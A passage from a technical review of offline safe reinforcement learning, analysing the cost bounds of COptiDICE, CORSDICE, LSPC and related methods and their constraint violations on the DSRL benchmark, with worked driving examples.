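p ln(p / 0.10) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / 0.90).

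At p = 0.145 the two terms are 0.054 and −0.044, which add up to 0.01, the value of ε, so the upper bound is about 0.145. Each costly step gets a weight of 1.45 and each harmless step a weight of 0.95. If the limit is 0.12, the plain estimate is below it but the upper bound is above it, so λ rises and training moves towards lower-cost behaviour.

For small problems, Lee and colleagues set ε = 0.1/N, where N is the number of logged trajectories. In the example, this rule gives the following bounds.

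| Logged trajectories | ε | Plain estimate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.145 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.114 |
| 2,000 | 0.00005 | 0.10 | 0.103 |

The margin shrinks because a large sample is less likely to be misleading by chance.

The idea comes from CoinDICE, a 2020 method that puts confidence intervals on the value of a given policy. With a suitable ε of order 1/N, CoinDICE provably gives a valid confidence limit as the log grows. COptiDICE saves computation by keeping w fixed while it reweights the samples, and it applies the bound to a policy that it chose using the same log. The CoinDICE proof doesn't cover either change, so ε in COptiDICE controls how cautious the method is but doesn't give a probability of violation.

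### States with no weight to raise

Reweighting can only change the importance of samples already in the log. If p̃ gave any weight to a state missing from the log, the KL divergence would be infinite and exceed every ε. The solution for p̃ is d_D multiplied by an exponential factor, so it gives no weight to states where d_D is zero.

A larger ε widens the margin, but the size of the margin depends on the costs in the log, not on how dangerous the missing states are. If the log contains no violations, the upper bound is 0 for every ε.

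Suppose the deployed policy in this example spends 3% of its steps in states missing from the log, and half of those steps are violations. Its true cost per step is 0.97 × 0.10 + 0.03 × 0.5 = 0.112. With 10 trajectories, the bound of 0.145 happens to be high enough, but with 2,000 it falls to 0.103, which is too low. If the behaviour policy never visits the dangerous states, collecting more trajectories shrinks the bound's margin without reducing the violations in those states.

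The derivation avoids this problem by assuming that the log covers every state-action pair, that is, d_D(s, a) > 0 for all of them. Lee and colleagues explain in an appendix that the algorithm still runs without this assumption, but it then solves a reduced CMDP that contains only the logged states and actions and uses the transition frequencies in the log as its transition probabilities. They consider this a valid approach offline because it keeps the policy away from unlogged actions.

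That defence is fair for actions, but a familiar action can still lead to an unlogged state, as with the two lorries. If a second lorry never pulled out behind the car in the log, that event has zero probability in the reduced CMDP. Both the plain estimate and the upper bound are then calculated as if it were impossible, even though the car is only doing what the drivers did.

With continuous actions, the bound also doesn't apply directly to the deployed policy. COptiDICE first finds w, then trains a network to imitate the logged actions, weighting each one by w. The bound describes the visits that w implies, but the network controls the car. Imitation errors can take the car to other states, and Levine and colleagues showed that such errors compound over an episode.

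### The experiments with COptiDICE

Lee and colleagues first ran 10,000 trials on randomly generated CMDPs with 50 states and four actions. The cost limit was 0.1 per step. One action always had zero cost, so a safe policy always existed, and the only reward was in a goal state that was hard to reach. The behaviour policy had a cost of either 0.09, within the limit, or 0.11, above it. The logs contained 10 to 2,000 trajectories of at most 50 steps each.

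When the log was small and came from the safe behaviour policy, a solver that treated the log's transition frequencies as exact violated the limit severely. Naive COptiDICE did better, as did C-SPIBB, a cautious offline method that Lee and colleagues adapted to handle costs, but neither met the limit reliably. Full COptiDICE kept to the limit much more strictly.

With the unsafe behaviour policy, every method except full COptiDICE severely violated the cost limit. Xu and colleagues described this conflict for mixed logs. COptiDICE generally met the limit here, though it lost some reward when the log was very small.

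The published curves plot the mean cost over all 10,000 trials, so they show that the upper bound lowers cost on average, but not how often an individual trial produces an unsafe policy.

Two variations of the experiment are relevant to distribution shift. The first kept the same logs but retrained every method for cost limits from 0.08 to 0.12. COptiDICE stayed robust, while the others failed most clearly at 0.08 and 0.09. The second restricted the behaviour policy to one, two or three of the four actions. With only the cost-free action in the log, no method could improve on the behaviour policy. With two or three actions, COptiDICE still had the best balance of reward and cost. This variation mainly tests how methods handle actions missing from the log. In a problem this small, COptiDICE never picks a missing action in a state that the log contains.

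The second set of experiments used four simulated control tasks from the Real-World RL suite: a cart with a pole, a walker, a quadruped and a humanoid. Each step that broke a constraint, such as one on the speed or angle of a joint, had a cost of 1. Lee and colleagues picked the constraint that was hardest for an online learner to satisfy. The cost limit allowed violations on 10% of steps for the cart and the walker, and on 30% for the quadruped and the humanoid. The logs had 1,000 or 5,000 episodes, 80% of them within the limit.

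| Method | Result on the four tasks |
|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning (imitates the log) | Generally within the limit, with low reward |
| CRR (offline method without costs) | Much higher reward, no assurance on cost |
| C-CRR (CRR with a cost critic and multiplier) | Lower cost than cloning on three tasks, but clearly less reward |
| Naive COptiDICE | Frequently above the limit |
| Full COptiDICE | More robust on cost, and much more reward than cloning |

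On the walker, the team also reduced the share of safe episodes from 80% to 50% and then to 20%. Reward and cost rose together for all methods. When most of the logged episodes were unsafe, naive COptiDICE violated the limit severely, and the full method violated it less.

The naive version differs from the full one only in not bounding the estimate from above, and it failed in both sets of experiments, so there is a good case for the bound. However, all of these policies ran in the same environment that produced their logs. Even then, COptiDICE later exceeded the limit on many DSRL tasks.

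### Later variants lose the cost estimate

COptiDICE extends OptiDICE, an earlier method that does not account for costs. Both belong to the DICE (stationary distribution correction estimation) family. OptiDICE does well on small problems but falls behind on large, continuous ones, so newer DICE methods, such as f-DVL and ODICE, adjust ν differently during training. *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2025) showed that this change makes the cost estimate invalid.

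The score e contains ν twice, once for the current state and once for the next. OptiDICE and COptiDICE adjust both. A semi-gradient update treats the next state's value as a fixed target and adjusts only the current one, as Q-learning does. ODICE still partly adjusts the next state's value. The newer methods also replace the starting states in the objective with logged states. To study the effect, Kim and colleagues built a simple version called SemiDICE. On one log from the simulated hopper, it scored 73.8, against 20.0 for OptiDICE.

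They trace part of the gain to a weakness in OptiDICE, which can give w = 0 to every action in a logged state, so the imitation step learns nothing there. COptiDICE uses the same formula for w, so its policy may also be untrained in some logged states, which matters if drift takes the policy to one of them. SemiDICE gives a nonzero w to at least one action in every logged state.

The drawback is that w no longer measures the same thing. Kim and colleagues proved that a SemiDICE solution satisfies

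Σ w(s, a) π_β(a | s) = 1 over all actions, in every state,

where π_β is the behaviour policy. This makes w a policy correction, the ratio π(a | s) / π_β(a | s). It measures how much more often the new policy picks an action once it is in a state. It contains no information about how much more often the policy gets there, because ν no longer enforces the flow constraint. Averaging wC over the log then gives the cost of the new policy's actions in the states that the old policy visited. The estimate leaves out drift altogether.

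In a hypothetical driving log, the car is squeezed between two lorries in 1% of steps. Half of those steps are violations whatever the car does, and no other steps are violations. The new policy overtakes more and gets into this position five times as often, but once there it acts as the logged drivers did. The stationary distribution correction for these steps is 5, which gives a cost of 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 per step. The policy correction is 1, which gives 0.005. With a limit of 0.01, the policy would pass on the second estimate, although its true cost is two and a half times the limit.

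The original COptiDICE avoids this defect because it uses the full gradient, which preserves the flow constraint. When Kim and colleagues compared methods on 300 random small problems, OptiDICE satisfied the constraint and the semi-gradient methods did not. f-DVL and ODICE were designed without a cost limit, so the defect doesn't arise in their intended use. It appears when someone adds a cost limit to a semi-gradient method the way COptiDICE added one to OptiDICE.

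### CORSDICE: putting the visits back

Kim and colleagues kept the semi-gradient update and repaired the estimate in a method called CORSDICE. Each training round has four steps:

1. SemiDICE finds the policy correction w(a | s) for the reward minus λ times the cost.
2. A second optimization finds w(s), the ratio of the new policy's visits to each state to the log's visits. The flow constraint determines this ratio uniquely.
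3. The product w(s) · w(a | s) restores the stationary distribution correction, and its average with C over the log gives the cost estimate that updates λ.
4. The policy network imitates the logged actions, weighted by w(a | s).

The team tested the repair by estimating the total reward of SemiDICE policies on three simulated robots. The typical error fell from 90.6 to 20.7 on Hopper, from 87.6 to 26.4 on HalfCheetah, and from 111.6 to 9.2 on Walker. These are errors in reward, but the same weights would apply to cost.

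On DSRL, CORSDICE was the only method in the comparison with a normalized cost below 1 on all 38 tasks, and it had the best result on 27 of them. The table compares its averages with those of BC-Safe, which imitates only the safe episodes in a log.

| DSRL task group | CORSDICE reward | CORSDICE normalized cost | BC-Safe reward | BC-Safe normalized cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium (21 robot tasks) | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
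| Bullet Safety Gym (8 robot tasks) | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| MetaDrive (9 driving tasks) | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.18 |

BC-Safe broke the limit on eight tasks, which its averages don't show. CORSDICE broke it on none, though ten of its 38 normalized costs were 0.9 or higher. When Kim and colleagues tightened the limit and retrained, CORSDICE's costs fell, whereas those of some other methods rose. In a separate comparison with tighter limits, D-CORSDICE, a version with a diffusion model, stayed within the limits on all 26 tasks, as did FISOR.

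I'm cautious about reading 38 out of 38 as a success rate for deployment. The team searched over values of α and reported the highest-reward agent among the safe ones. They could only tell which agents were safe by running them in the simulator, and offline learning is supposed to avoid such trials. The comparison between methods is reasonable because the other methods had the same tuning budget. But the result shows that a safe setting existed for each task, and a company with only logged data would have no sure way to find it.

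CORSDICE also has no equivalent of COptiDICE's upper bound. It constrains the plain estimate, which led to violations in Lee and colleagues' experiments, and relies on that estimate being more accurate. Missing states remain a problem because w(s) is a ratio with the log's visits as the denominator, so it is defined only for logged states.

### LSPC and its violation bound

LSPC (latent safety-prioritized constraints), the method by Koirala and colleagues that the previous section compared with CPQ, has a different kind of guarantee. The guarantee is an explicit bound on how far a policy's cost can exceed the limit, and the bound shrinks as the logged dataset grows.

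LSPC first trains cost critics on logged actions only. It then trains its CVAE to reproduce those actions, weighting each one by exp(2(V_c(s) − Q_c(s, a))), where V_c(s) is the cost estimate for the state and Q_c(s, a) is the cost estimate for the action in that state. An action whose estimated cost is 0.5 below V_c gets a weight of about 2.7, and one whose estimated cost is 0.5 above gets about 0.37. The decoder therefore learns to turn codes near zero into actions that are similar to the logged ones and relatively safe.

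The LSPC-S policy draws codes at random from a narrow range around zero. The LSPC-O policy uses another network, trained to choose the code in that range that leads to the most reward. LSPC-O had a normalized cost below the limit of 1 on each of the 28 DSRL tasks. LSPC-S, meant to be the more cautious, exceeded the limit on one walking task.

The bound compares three policies: the learned policy π, the safe policy π_s that the CVAE represents, and π*, the best policy that meets the limit κ. It assumes that KL(π ‖ π_s) ≤ ε₁ and KL(π_s ‖ π*) ≤ ε₂. Then

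V_c(π) − κ ≤ 2C_m / (1 − γ)² · ( √(ε₁/2) + √(ε₂/2) ),

where V_c(π) is the policy's expected discounted cost and C_m is the largest possible cost of one step. The argument runs as follows. If π and π* choose similar actions, they visit similar states, although small differences in action add up over an episode and contribute one factor of 1/(1 − γ). Similar visits mean similar total costs, which contributes the other. Since π* is within the limit, π can't be far above it.

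The bound is too loose to certify a policy. With C_m = 1 and γ = 0.99, the value used in the experiments, the bound's leading factor is 20,000, while the discounted cost cannot exceed 100. If ε₁ and ε₂ are equal, both must be below about 0.0000125 for the bound to rule anything out.

The assumptions are also hard to check. The CVAE supports them only where it has training data, and π* may visit other states. If π* always takes the same action in some state and π_s sometimes takes another, KL(π_s ‖ π*) is infinite. LSPC's training also doesn't use the limit κ. In practice, the width of the range of codes controls cost, and Koirala and colleagues list the lack of a theory connecting the two as a limitation.

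### Why the bound shrinks with more data

A further result assumes that a log of N samples includes some safe ones and that training can match π* at the logged states. The average divergence between π and π* over the states that the behaviour policy visits then differs from the average in the log by a sampling error of order 1/√N. The bound depends on the square root of the divergence, so the bound on the excess cost shrinks as 1/N^(1/4). Reducing it to χ takes on the order of 1/χ⁴ samples, so halving the permitted excess takes 16 times as much data. Koirala and colleagues conclude that an unlimited log would guarantee that the cost limit is met.

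One step in the proof doesn't hold in general. The excess cost depends on how much π and π* differ on average over the states that π* visits, but the log gives an average over the states that the behaviour policy visits. Converting the second average to the first requires weighting each state by the ratio of π*'s visits to the behaviour policy's visits. The proof drops this ratio because its average is 1.

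That is wrong when the policies differ most in states that π* visits often and the log rarely contains. Suppose π* spends half its time in states that make up 1% of the log. Suppose also that, on a scale from 0 to 1, π and π* differ by 0.8 in those states and by 0.02 elsewhere. The average difference is then about 0.03 over the log's states and 0.41 over the states π* visits.

Restoring the ratio fixes the argument. If π* visits no state more than B times as often as it appears in the log, the required log size is of order B²/χ⁴. In the example B is 50, so the log would have to be 2,500 times larger. If π* visits a state that the log never contains, B is infinite and no log is large enough. The LSPC bound therefore requires the same coverage condition as the other guarantees, which its published form omits.

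### More data from the same roads

Even the repaired bound assumes that the car will drive in the environment that produced the log. Suppose the best dry-road policy has a cost per trip of 9 on dry roads and 15 on ice, against a limit of 10. As the company adds more dry-road trips, the sampling error goes to zero and the learned policy approaches the best dry-road policy, so its cost on ice approaches 15, a normalized cost of 1.5. Only data from icy roads, or an assumption about how ice changes braking, could help.

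A policy won't necessarily fail under a change that its bound doesn't cover. Koirala and colleagues tested this in MetaDrive, a driving simulator. They trained one agent on easy roads with sparse traffic and another on hard roads with dense traffic, then ran both in other settings without retraining. The easy roads consisted of a straight, a curve and another straight, the medium roads had junctions, and the hard roads had a T-junction, an exit ramp and a roundabout. Traffic density varied by a factor of two.

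Both agents' average cost over 20 episodes stayed within every limit in every setting. The agent trained on data from hard roads earned more reward on easier ones, while the agent trained on data from easy roads earned less on the others, especially the medium roads. The easy-road agent may have stayed within the limits partly because it made less progress and so met fewer hazards.

This is encouraging evidence about new road layouts and heavier traffic, but it comes from two agents in one simulator, and the number and width of the lanes stayed the same throughout. The experiment did not vary the road surface or the car's brakes, so the icy-road case remains untested.

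## How often the methods break the limit on the DSRL benchmark

DSRL, a benchmark that Liu and colleagues first released in 2023, is the broadest test of CPQ and COptiDICE. It has 38 tasks, and each trained policy runs in the simulator that produced its training log. COptiDICE exceeded the cost limit on 30 tasks and CPQ on 18. A policy that only imitated the safe logged episodes exceeded the limit on 7. The tasks were the same during logging and testing, so these violations come from policy drift and from errors in the methods' cost estimates.

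### The tasks and their logs

DSRL draws on three existing simulation suites.

| Suite | Tasks | What the policy has to do | Steps per episode | Cost limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium | 21 | Steer a small robot through a navigation task (16 tasks), or run or swim below a speed limit (5 tasks) | 500 or 1,000 | 20, 40, 80 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym | 8 | Run or circle as a ball, car, drone or four-legged "ant" without speeding or leaving the permitted area | 100 to 500 | 10, 20, 40 |
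| MetaDrive | 9 | Drive a car through traffic without colliding, speeding or leaving the road | 1,000 | 10, 20, 40 |

To produce the logs, Liu and colleagues trained a range of safe reinforcement learning algorithms online while gradually raising or lowering the cost limit, so the policies varied in how fast and how cautiously they moved. In MetaDrive, they also varied how aggressively a standard driver model drove. They then plotted every trajectory by its total cost and total reward, and deleted some where the points were dense. More than 75,000 trajectories remain, with the number per task ranging from 651 for the running car to 5,728 for the circling ant.

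This thinning gives unusual episodes much more weight than they would have in the delivery company's logs, where most trips would be routine and very few would be extremely fast or dangerous. That should help a learner that needs examples of both safe and unsafe behaviour. But the filter compares only total cost and reward, so two trips with a cost of 8 and the same reward count as near-duplicates, even if one driver tailgated in a tunnel and the other on an open road. Deleting one of them may remove the only record of some states, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some discarded trajectories were not redundant. A log can therefore cover the range of total costs and rewards evenly and still lack the coverage of states and actions that the guarantees in earlier sections require.

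Luck also affects the Safety-Gymnasium logs. Some navigation tasks start from random positions, so the robot sometimes has a clear path to its goal. The log then contains an episode with high reward and no cost that took little skill. A policy that copies it may well hit an obstacle when the path is blocked.

Liu and colleagues trained a separate policy for each limit with every method except the sequence model CDT. They used three random seeds and ran each final policy for 20 episodes per limit. The published normalized cost is the average over all 180 episodes (3 limits × 3 seeds × 20 episodes). They also report a normalized reward, where 0 is the lowest total reward recorded for the task and 1 is the highest.

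### Violations by method

The table counts the tasks on which each method's average normalized cost was above 1. The last column counts the tasks on which the method stayed within the limit and had a normalized reward above 0.1. That cutoff is arbitrary, but it excludes policies that do almost nothing.

| Method | Safety-Gymnasium (21) | Bullet-Safety-Gym (8) | MetaDrive (9) | Over the limit (of 38) | Within the limit, reward above 0.1 |
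|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC-All (imitates the whole log) | 15 | 7 | 9 | 31 | 7 |
| BC-Safe (imitates safe episodes) | 4 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 26 |
| CDT | 12 | 3 | 2 | 17 | 20 |
| BCQ-Lagrangian | 15 | 7 | 8 | 30 | 8 |
| BEAR-Lagrangian | 17 | 7 | 0 | 24 | 5 |
| CPQ | 14 | 4 | 0 | 18 | 6 |
| COptiDICE | 15 | 6 | 9 | 30 | 8 |

BC-All has no cost objective, so its violations on 31 tasks mainly reflect how much unsafe behaviour the logs contain. COptiDICE and BCQ-Lagrangian have a cost objective, but each broke the limit on 30 tasks, only one fewer.

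BC-Safe trains only on episodes that stayed within the limit, so its seven violations are fairly direct evidence of drift. Its normalized cost was 3.38 on CarCircle2, a harder version of a task in which a car has to circle within boundaries. Small imitation errors can push the car across a boundary that the logged cars mostly stayed within, and the safe episodes may contain few examples of how to get back.

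CPQ had some of the largest violations. On CarButton2, in which a simulated car has to reach buttons among obstacles, its normalized cost was 12.51. The highest-cost trajectory in the task's log has a cost of 300. A policy that repeated it in every episode would score 15 against the limit of 20, 7.5 against 40 and 3.75 against 80, an average of 8.75. CPQ scored higher, so for at least one limit its policies had a higher average cost than any trajectory in the log. The same is true of CarButton1, where CPQ scored 9.66 and a policy repeating the log's highest-cost trajectory would score 7.29.

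A policy trained from a log can cost more than the worst episode in that log, and this happens with methods other than CPQ, including one that has no critic. On the HalfCheetah speed task, the worst logged trajectory would again score 7.29, but BCQ-Lagrangian scored 18.21 and BC-All scored 13.1. BC-All imitated a log in which no episode cost more than 250, yet its own episodes averaged about 450. A plausible explanation is that the policy started running too fast and, unlike the logged policies, seldom slowed down again.

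In MetaDrive, CPQ failed in the opposite way. Its average normalized cost was 0.06 and its average normalized reward was −0.06, so it earned less reward than the worst logged drive. A car that hardly moves would produce figures like these. BEAR-Lagrangian also met the limit on all nine driving tasks, with an average reward of 0.02. Counting only violations therefore makes both methods look better than they are. CPQ stayed within the limit on 20 of the 38 tasks, but on 14 of those its normalized reward was below 0.05.

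### Are cost estimates to blame?

The results fit Liu and colleagues' view, from the first section, that errors in cost estimates cause both the risky and the overcautious policies. BC-Safe and CDT don't rely on a cost critic, and they have the highest figures in the last column, 26 and 20. The methods that estimate a cost have figures between 5 and 8. But BC-Safe and CDT also imitate logged behaviour more directly, so they may drift less from the data. Comparing the critics' estimates with the measured costs would help to separate these two explanations, but Liu and colleagues don't report them together.

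Episode length probably also matters. Safety-Gymnasium and Bullet-Safety-Gym have almost identical tasks in which a car drives in a circle. All seven methods had a lower normalized cost in the Bullet version. CPQ, for example, scored 0.33 there, against 2.29 and 2.69 on the two Safety-Gymnasium versions. Liu and colleagues point to Bullet's shorter episodes, which last 300 steps instead of 500, and to differences in the simulators' time steps. The difference is in the direction one would expect from Levine and colleagues' result on compounding errors, but the simulators differ in too many ways for this to be a clean test.

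### Averaging over three limits

A method's average normalized cost can be below 1 even if it breaks one of the limits. Suppose a Safety-Gymnasium policy ignores the limit and always has a cost of 34. Its normalized cost is 1.7 at the limit of 20, 0.85 at 40 and about 0.43 at 80. The average is 0.99, so the task counts as safe, although the policy exceeded the tightest limit by 70%.

An average above 1 requires a normalized cost above 1 for at least one limit, so the counts in the table are minimums. CPQ exceeded at least one limit on 18 tasks, and possibly on several others.

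The three limits also differ in difficulty. Liu and colleagues note that a low limit leaves the learner with few safe trajectories and many risky ones that earn high rewards. A company that needs the tightest limit would want the results for that limit alone, which the averages don't provide.

### Tests with altered logs

Liu and colleagues also used DSRL's filters to alter the logs of the Safety-Gymnasium and Bullet tasks before training, and plotted the average results for each suite.

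The DSRL experiments also tested the methods on less data by deleting a share of the trajectories. Most methods then had higher costs, especially BCQ-Lagrangian and CPQ, but CDT performed well on sparse logs. The higher costs agree with the theory in earlier sections, where the error in a cost estimate shrinks as the log grows. However, deleting trajectories can also remove particular states from the log, and the test doesn't separate this effect from that of a smaller sample.

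To make a **tempting log**, they divided the ranges of cost and reward in half and deleted the high-reward trajectories from the low-cost half. For the delivery company, this would delete the records of every driver who was both fast and careful. The remaining drivers are either slow and careful or fast and dangerous, so speed appears to require danger. In the Bullet tasks, methods trained on such logs usually produced policies with high reward and high cost.

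In the opposite test, they deleted the high-reward trajectories from the high-cost half, and costs tended to fall. Risky driving no longer appeared to earn high rewards, so the learner was less likely to copy it. Together, the two tests show that a policy's safety depends on which safe alternatives the log contains, as well as how many unsafe episodes.

**Missing cost ranges.** The same filter can delete every trajectory within a chosen range of costs. If the limit is 20 and the log has no episodes with costs between 10 and 30, the learner must infer what behaviour near the limit looks like from episodes well above and below it. Liu and colleagues propose this test but report results only for the two reward-based deletions above.

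In a test of false labels, 1%, 5% or 10% of high-cost trajectories were relabelled as having high reward and a cost below the limit. This imitates faulty recording, such as when a broken distance sensor makes tailgating look like careful driving. Several methods did much worse, including CPQ on the Safety-Gymnasium tasks, where its reward fell and its cost rose. CPQ's main defence is to raise the cost of actions that look unfamiliar. Mislabelled actions look familiar because they are in the dataset, so the cost critic learns their false low cost.

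None of these tests alters the simulator, so they are evidence about coverage and data quality but not about a changed deployment setting.

### Tuning with the simulator

Liu and colleagues rank four criteria for judging a method, in this order: staying within the limit, earning reward, generalizing (which includes coping with situations that the log does not cover), and tolerating outliers. They say that the benchmark centres on the first two, and offer the filters as a way to examine the others.

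Even the results on the first two criteria depend on trials in the simulator, which an offline learner wouldn't have. Liu and colleagues tuned the methods by running trained policies there. They first adjusted general settings, such as the learning rate, with no cost limit. They then set the limit to 40 and searched for the best safety settings, such as the weight on cost, before tuning the settings specific to each method. They wanted to measure the most each method could achieve, and they describe tuning without trials as an open research problem.

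As with CORSDICE, the results are therefore probably better than someone with only logged data would get. A limit of 40 is also the loosest of the three used in the Bullet and MetaDrive tasks, so the safety settings may not suit the tighter limits of 10 and 20.

### Tighter limits since 2025

Later papers keep DSRL's tasks but often lower the limits. Hu and colleagues set the limit to 10 for every task. Keswani and colleagues use 10 for Safety-Gymnasium and 5 for the other two suites. If each violating step adds 1 to the cost, then at a limit of 5 it adds 0.2 to the normalized cost, and an episode with six such steps exceeds the limit.

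*Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2025) compared nine methods at a limit of 5 on the eight Bullet tasks. The table shows the results for the five older methods next to their original DSRL results on the same tasks.

| Method | Over the limit in the original results (limits 10, 20, 40) | Over the limit at 5 |
|---|---|---|
| BC-Safe | 2 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
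| CDT | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| CPQ | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| COptiDICE | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| BEAR-Lagrangian | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

The results changed most for BC-Safe, the safest method in the original table. A tighter limit leaves it fewer episodes to imitate, and imitation errors that were harmless at a limit of 20 can put it over a limit of 5. CPQ exceeded the limit on slightly fewer tasks, but its normalized reward was 0.03 or lower on three of the five tasks where it stayed within the limit.

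Chemingui and colleagues' own method, O3SRL, was within the limit on all eight tasks. It trains an ordinary offline learner on a penalized reward,

r − λ(c − (1 − γ)κ),

where κ is the cost limit and λ is the weight on cost. The main difference from earlier multiplier methods is how it chooses λ. O3SRL picks from five values between 0 and 5 and treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, like choosing repeatedly among slot machines with unknown payouts. After every ten training updates, an algorithm called EXP3 shifts probability towards values of λ that give the policy a low penalized return. If the policy is over the limit, large values of λ give the lowest returns, so they become more likely and training penalizes cost more heavily. If the policy is under the limit, small values become more likely.

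This avoids separately estimating each new policy's cost, which is often unstable, though EXP3 still needs a rough estimate of the penalized return. Chemingui and colleagues prove that the method gets close to the best solution, with an error that includes the offline learner's own error. They note that this error depends on how well the log covers the optimal policy. The proof applies to an average of the policies from all training rounds, but the experiments use only the last policy.

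Their tests with a fixed λ show why it is hard to choose. On DroneCircle with a limit of 5, they trained policies at five weights. From the lowest weight to the highest, the normalized costs were 18.18, 16.52, 2.47, 0.00 and 0.00. Moving from the third weight to the fourth cut the cost from about two and a half times the limit to zero, while the reward fell only from 0.55 to 0.47. Without running the policies, it would be hard to tell whether a given weight would keep the cost within the limit.

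O3SRL adjusts the weight automatically, but the user still has to choose its maximum. With a maximum of 2 instead of 5, the method exceeded the limit on five of the eight tasks, and its normalized cost on DroneCircle was 13.32. A maximum of 10 kept all eight within the limit but reduced the reward on six of them. A cautious user could pick a high maximum and accept a lower reward, but couldn't tell from the log alone how high the maximum needs to be.

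In another test with a limit of 10, O3SRL met the limit on six of seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks and exceeded it on the seventh, PointCircle1, with a normalized cost of 1.31. All seven were circling or speed tasks. The test included no MetaDrive tasks and none of the Button tasks, where CPQ had its largest violations.

A method's average cost can also be safe when one of its training runs produced an unsafe policy. This matters because a company would normally deploy only one policy. On DroneRun, O3SRL's mean normalized cost over three runs was 0.68, which counts as safe, but the standard deviation was 1.18. Costs cannot be negative, so three runs can have that mean and spread only if two had almost no cost and the third had a normalized cost of about 2.04, roughly twice the limit.

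### DRCORL and its eleven tasks

In *Don't Trade Off Safety*, Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) report similarly strong results for a method called DRCORL. It trains a diffusion model, which generates samples by gradually removing noise, to imitate the logged actions, then trains a simpler and faster policy to stay close to that model. To estimate the policy's cost, DRCORL averages the estimates of several cost critics and adds a multiple of how much they differ, which makes it more cautious where they differ more. It updates the policy to increase reward when the estimated cost is well below the limit, and to reduce cost when it is well above. In between, it combines the two updates and, if they conflict, removes the part of each that works against the other.

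DRCORL's normalized cost stayed below the limit of 1 on all 11 DSRL tasks tested, with a maximum of 0.89. BC-Safe exceeded the limit on 4 of them, CPQ on 6, CDT on 7 and COptiDICE on 9. Guo and colleagues say DRCORL performs well with the same settings across tasks, which would make it less dependent on tuning in a simulator. Ten of the tasks came from Safety-Gymnasium, one from Bullet and none from MetaDrive.

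The preprint version, *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* (2025), makes the assumptions clearer. The fully offline method decides whether a policy is over the limit by averaging the critics' estimates over randomly chosen logged states, assuming these resemble the states in which episodes start. Critics trained on the same log can all be wrong about the same missing state, so disagreement between them is also an imperfect warning. One of the paper's bounds limits the policy's cost to that of the behaviour policy plus a term that grows with the distance between the two policies. Like the coverage inequality in the first section, this bound is of little help if the logged behaviour was itself over the limit.

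The preprint also describes an optional extension that gives the learner limited access to a simulator, to check the policy's cost or collect a few new trajectories. This would reduce errors from drift, but the learning would no longer be purely offline. Guo and colleagues list zero violations as a goal that remains hard to reach offline. Their results are consistent with this, since at a limit of 10 a normalized cost of 0.89 still means a cost of about 9 per episode.

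### Comparing recent scores

Of these newer methods, Kim and colleagues' CORSDICE has the widest coverage, meeting the limit on all 38 tasks. The newer methods improve on the 2024 results for average cost in familiar simulators. The next section covers a stricter comparison on 26 tasks. Scores from different papers are hard to combine into one ranking, however. On the HalfCheetah speed task, CPQ's normalized cost is 0.74 in Liu and colleagues' table and 14.70 in Guo and colleagues'. Guo and colleagues' tighter limit explains only part of the gap. If CPQ's policies behaved alike under the three limits in Liu and colleagues' table, a score of 0.74 would correspond to a cost of about 25 per episode, or a normalized cost of 2.5 at a limit of 10.

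The choice of which policy to report can matter as much. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) describes an earlier method whose developers trained it for a million steps, tested the policy every 20,000 steps and reported the best of the 50 results. The paper points out that standard DSRL methods have no access to the simulator during training, and it evaluates only the final policy of each run. If each test uses only a few episodes, the low cost of the best policy may also be partly due to luck.

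The definition of normalized cost varies between papers. DSRL divides a policy's cost by the cost limit, so anything above 1 is a violation. *Beyond Hard Constraints* divides by the range of costs in the log instead. If the logged costs run from 0 to 250 and the limit is 10, a policy with a cost of 25 scores 2.5 on DSRL's scale and 0.1 on the other.

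## FISOR: learning which states can still be kept safe

CPQ and COptiDICE limit only the average cost. FISOR (feasibility-guided safe offline RL; Zheng et al., 2024) aims for the hard constraint that no step may be unsafe. It uses the log to estimate the feasible region, the set of states from which some policy can avoid every future violation. It then trains its policy to maximize reward inside that region and reduce violations outside it, with no cost limit to set. In its first tests, FISOR stayed under strict cost limits on all 26 tasks, but its cost was above zero on most of them.

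### The worst violation still to come

The feasible region comes from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a part of control theory used to find the states from which a system can stay safe. It starts with a function h(s) that is positive if state s is unsafe and zero or negative if it is safe. For the delivery car, h could be 10 minus the distance in metres to the vehicle ahead. At a distance of 14 metres, h is −4, and at 7 metres, it is 3.

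The value of a state is the worst h that the best policy would still encounter:

V_h(s) = min over policies of ( max over future steps of h(sₜ) ).

Suppose the car is 30 metres behind a slower lorry. If it brakes now, the gap shrinks to 14 metres before it grows again. If it coasts, the gap shrinks to 7 metres, and if it accelerates, it hits the lorry. The worst values of h are −4, 3 and 10 respectively. V_h is the lowest of these, −4, so the state is feasible. If the car is only 20 metres behind at the same speed, the gap might shrink to 8 metres even if it brakes hard. V_h would then be 2, and the state would be infeasible although nothing unsafe has happened yet. The feasible region is the set of states with V_h(s) ≤ 0. A matching function, Q_h(s, a), gives the worst future h if the car takes action a now and then follows the safest policy.

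If the car is in a feasible state and takes an action with Q_h ≤ 0, the next state is also feasible, so the car again has an action with Q_h ≤ 0. Repeating the argument shows that the car can stay in the feasible region at every step of any trip that starts there.

With a total-cost critic, the same requirement would be that predicted future cost is zero. Cost is never negative, so a safe state has a value of exactly zero, and any overestimate makes it look unsafe. V_h can fall below zero, so a safe state can still be recognized as safe when its value is slightly overestimated.

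Engineers traditionally compute V_h on a grid of states with a known model of the dynamics. For a simple car with two position coordinates and a heading, one recent test used 91 × 91 × 40 cells, about 331,000. Each additional variable multiplies the number of cells, so the method is impractical for a robot with dozens of variables. FISOR has no model of the dynamics, so it has to learn V_h from logged transitions.

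### Learning the region without trying new actions

V_h satisfies a one-step rule. The worst violation from here on is either the present one or the worst one after the best next action:

V_h(s) = max{ h(s), min over actions of V_h(s′) }.

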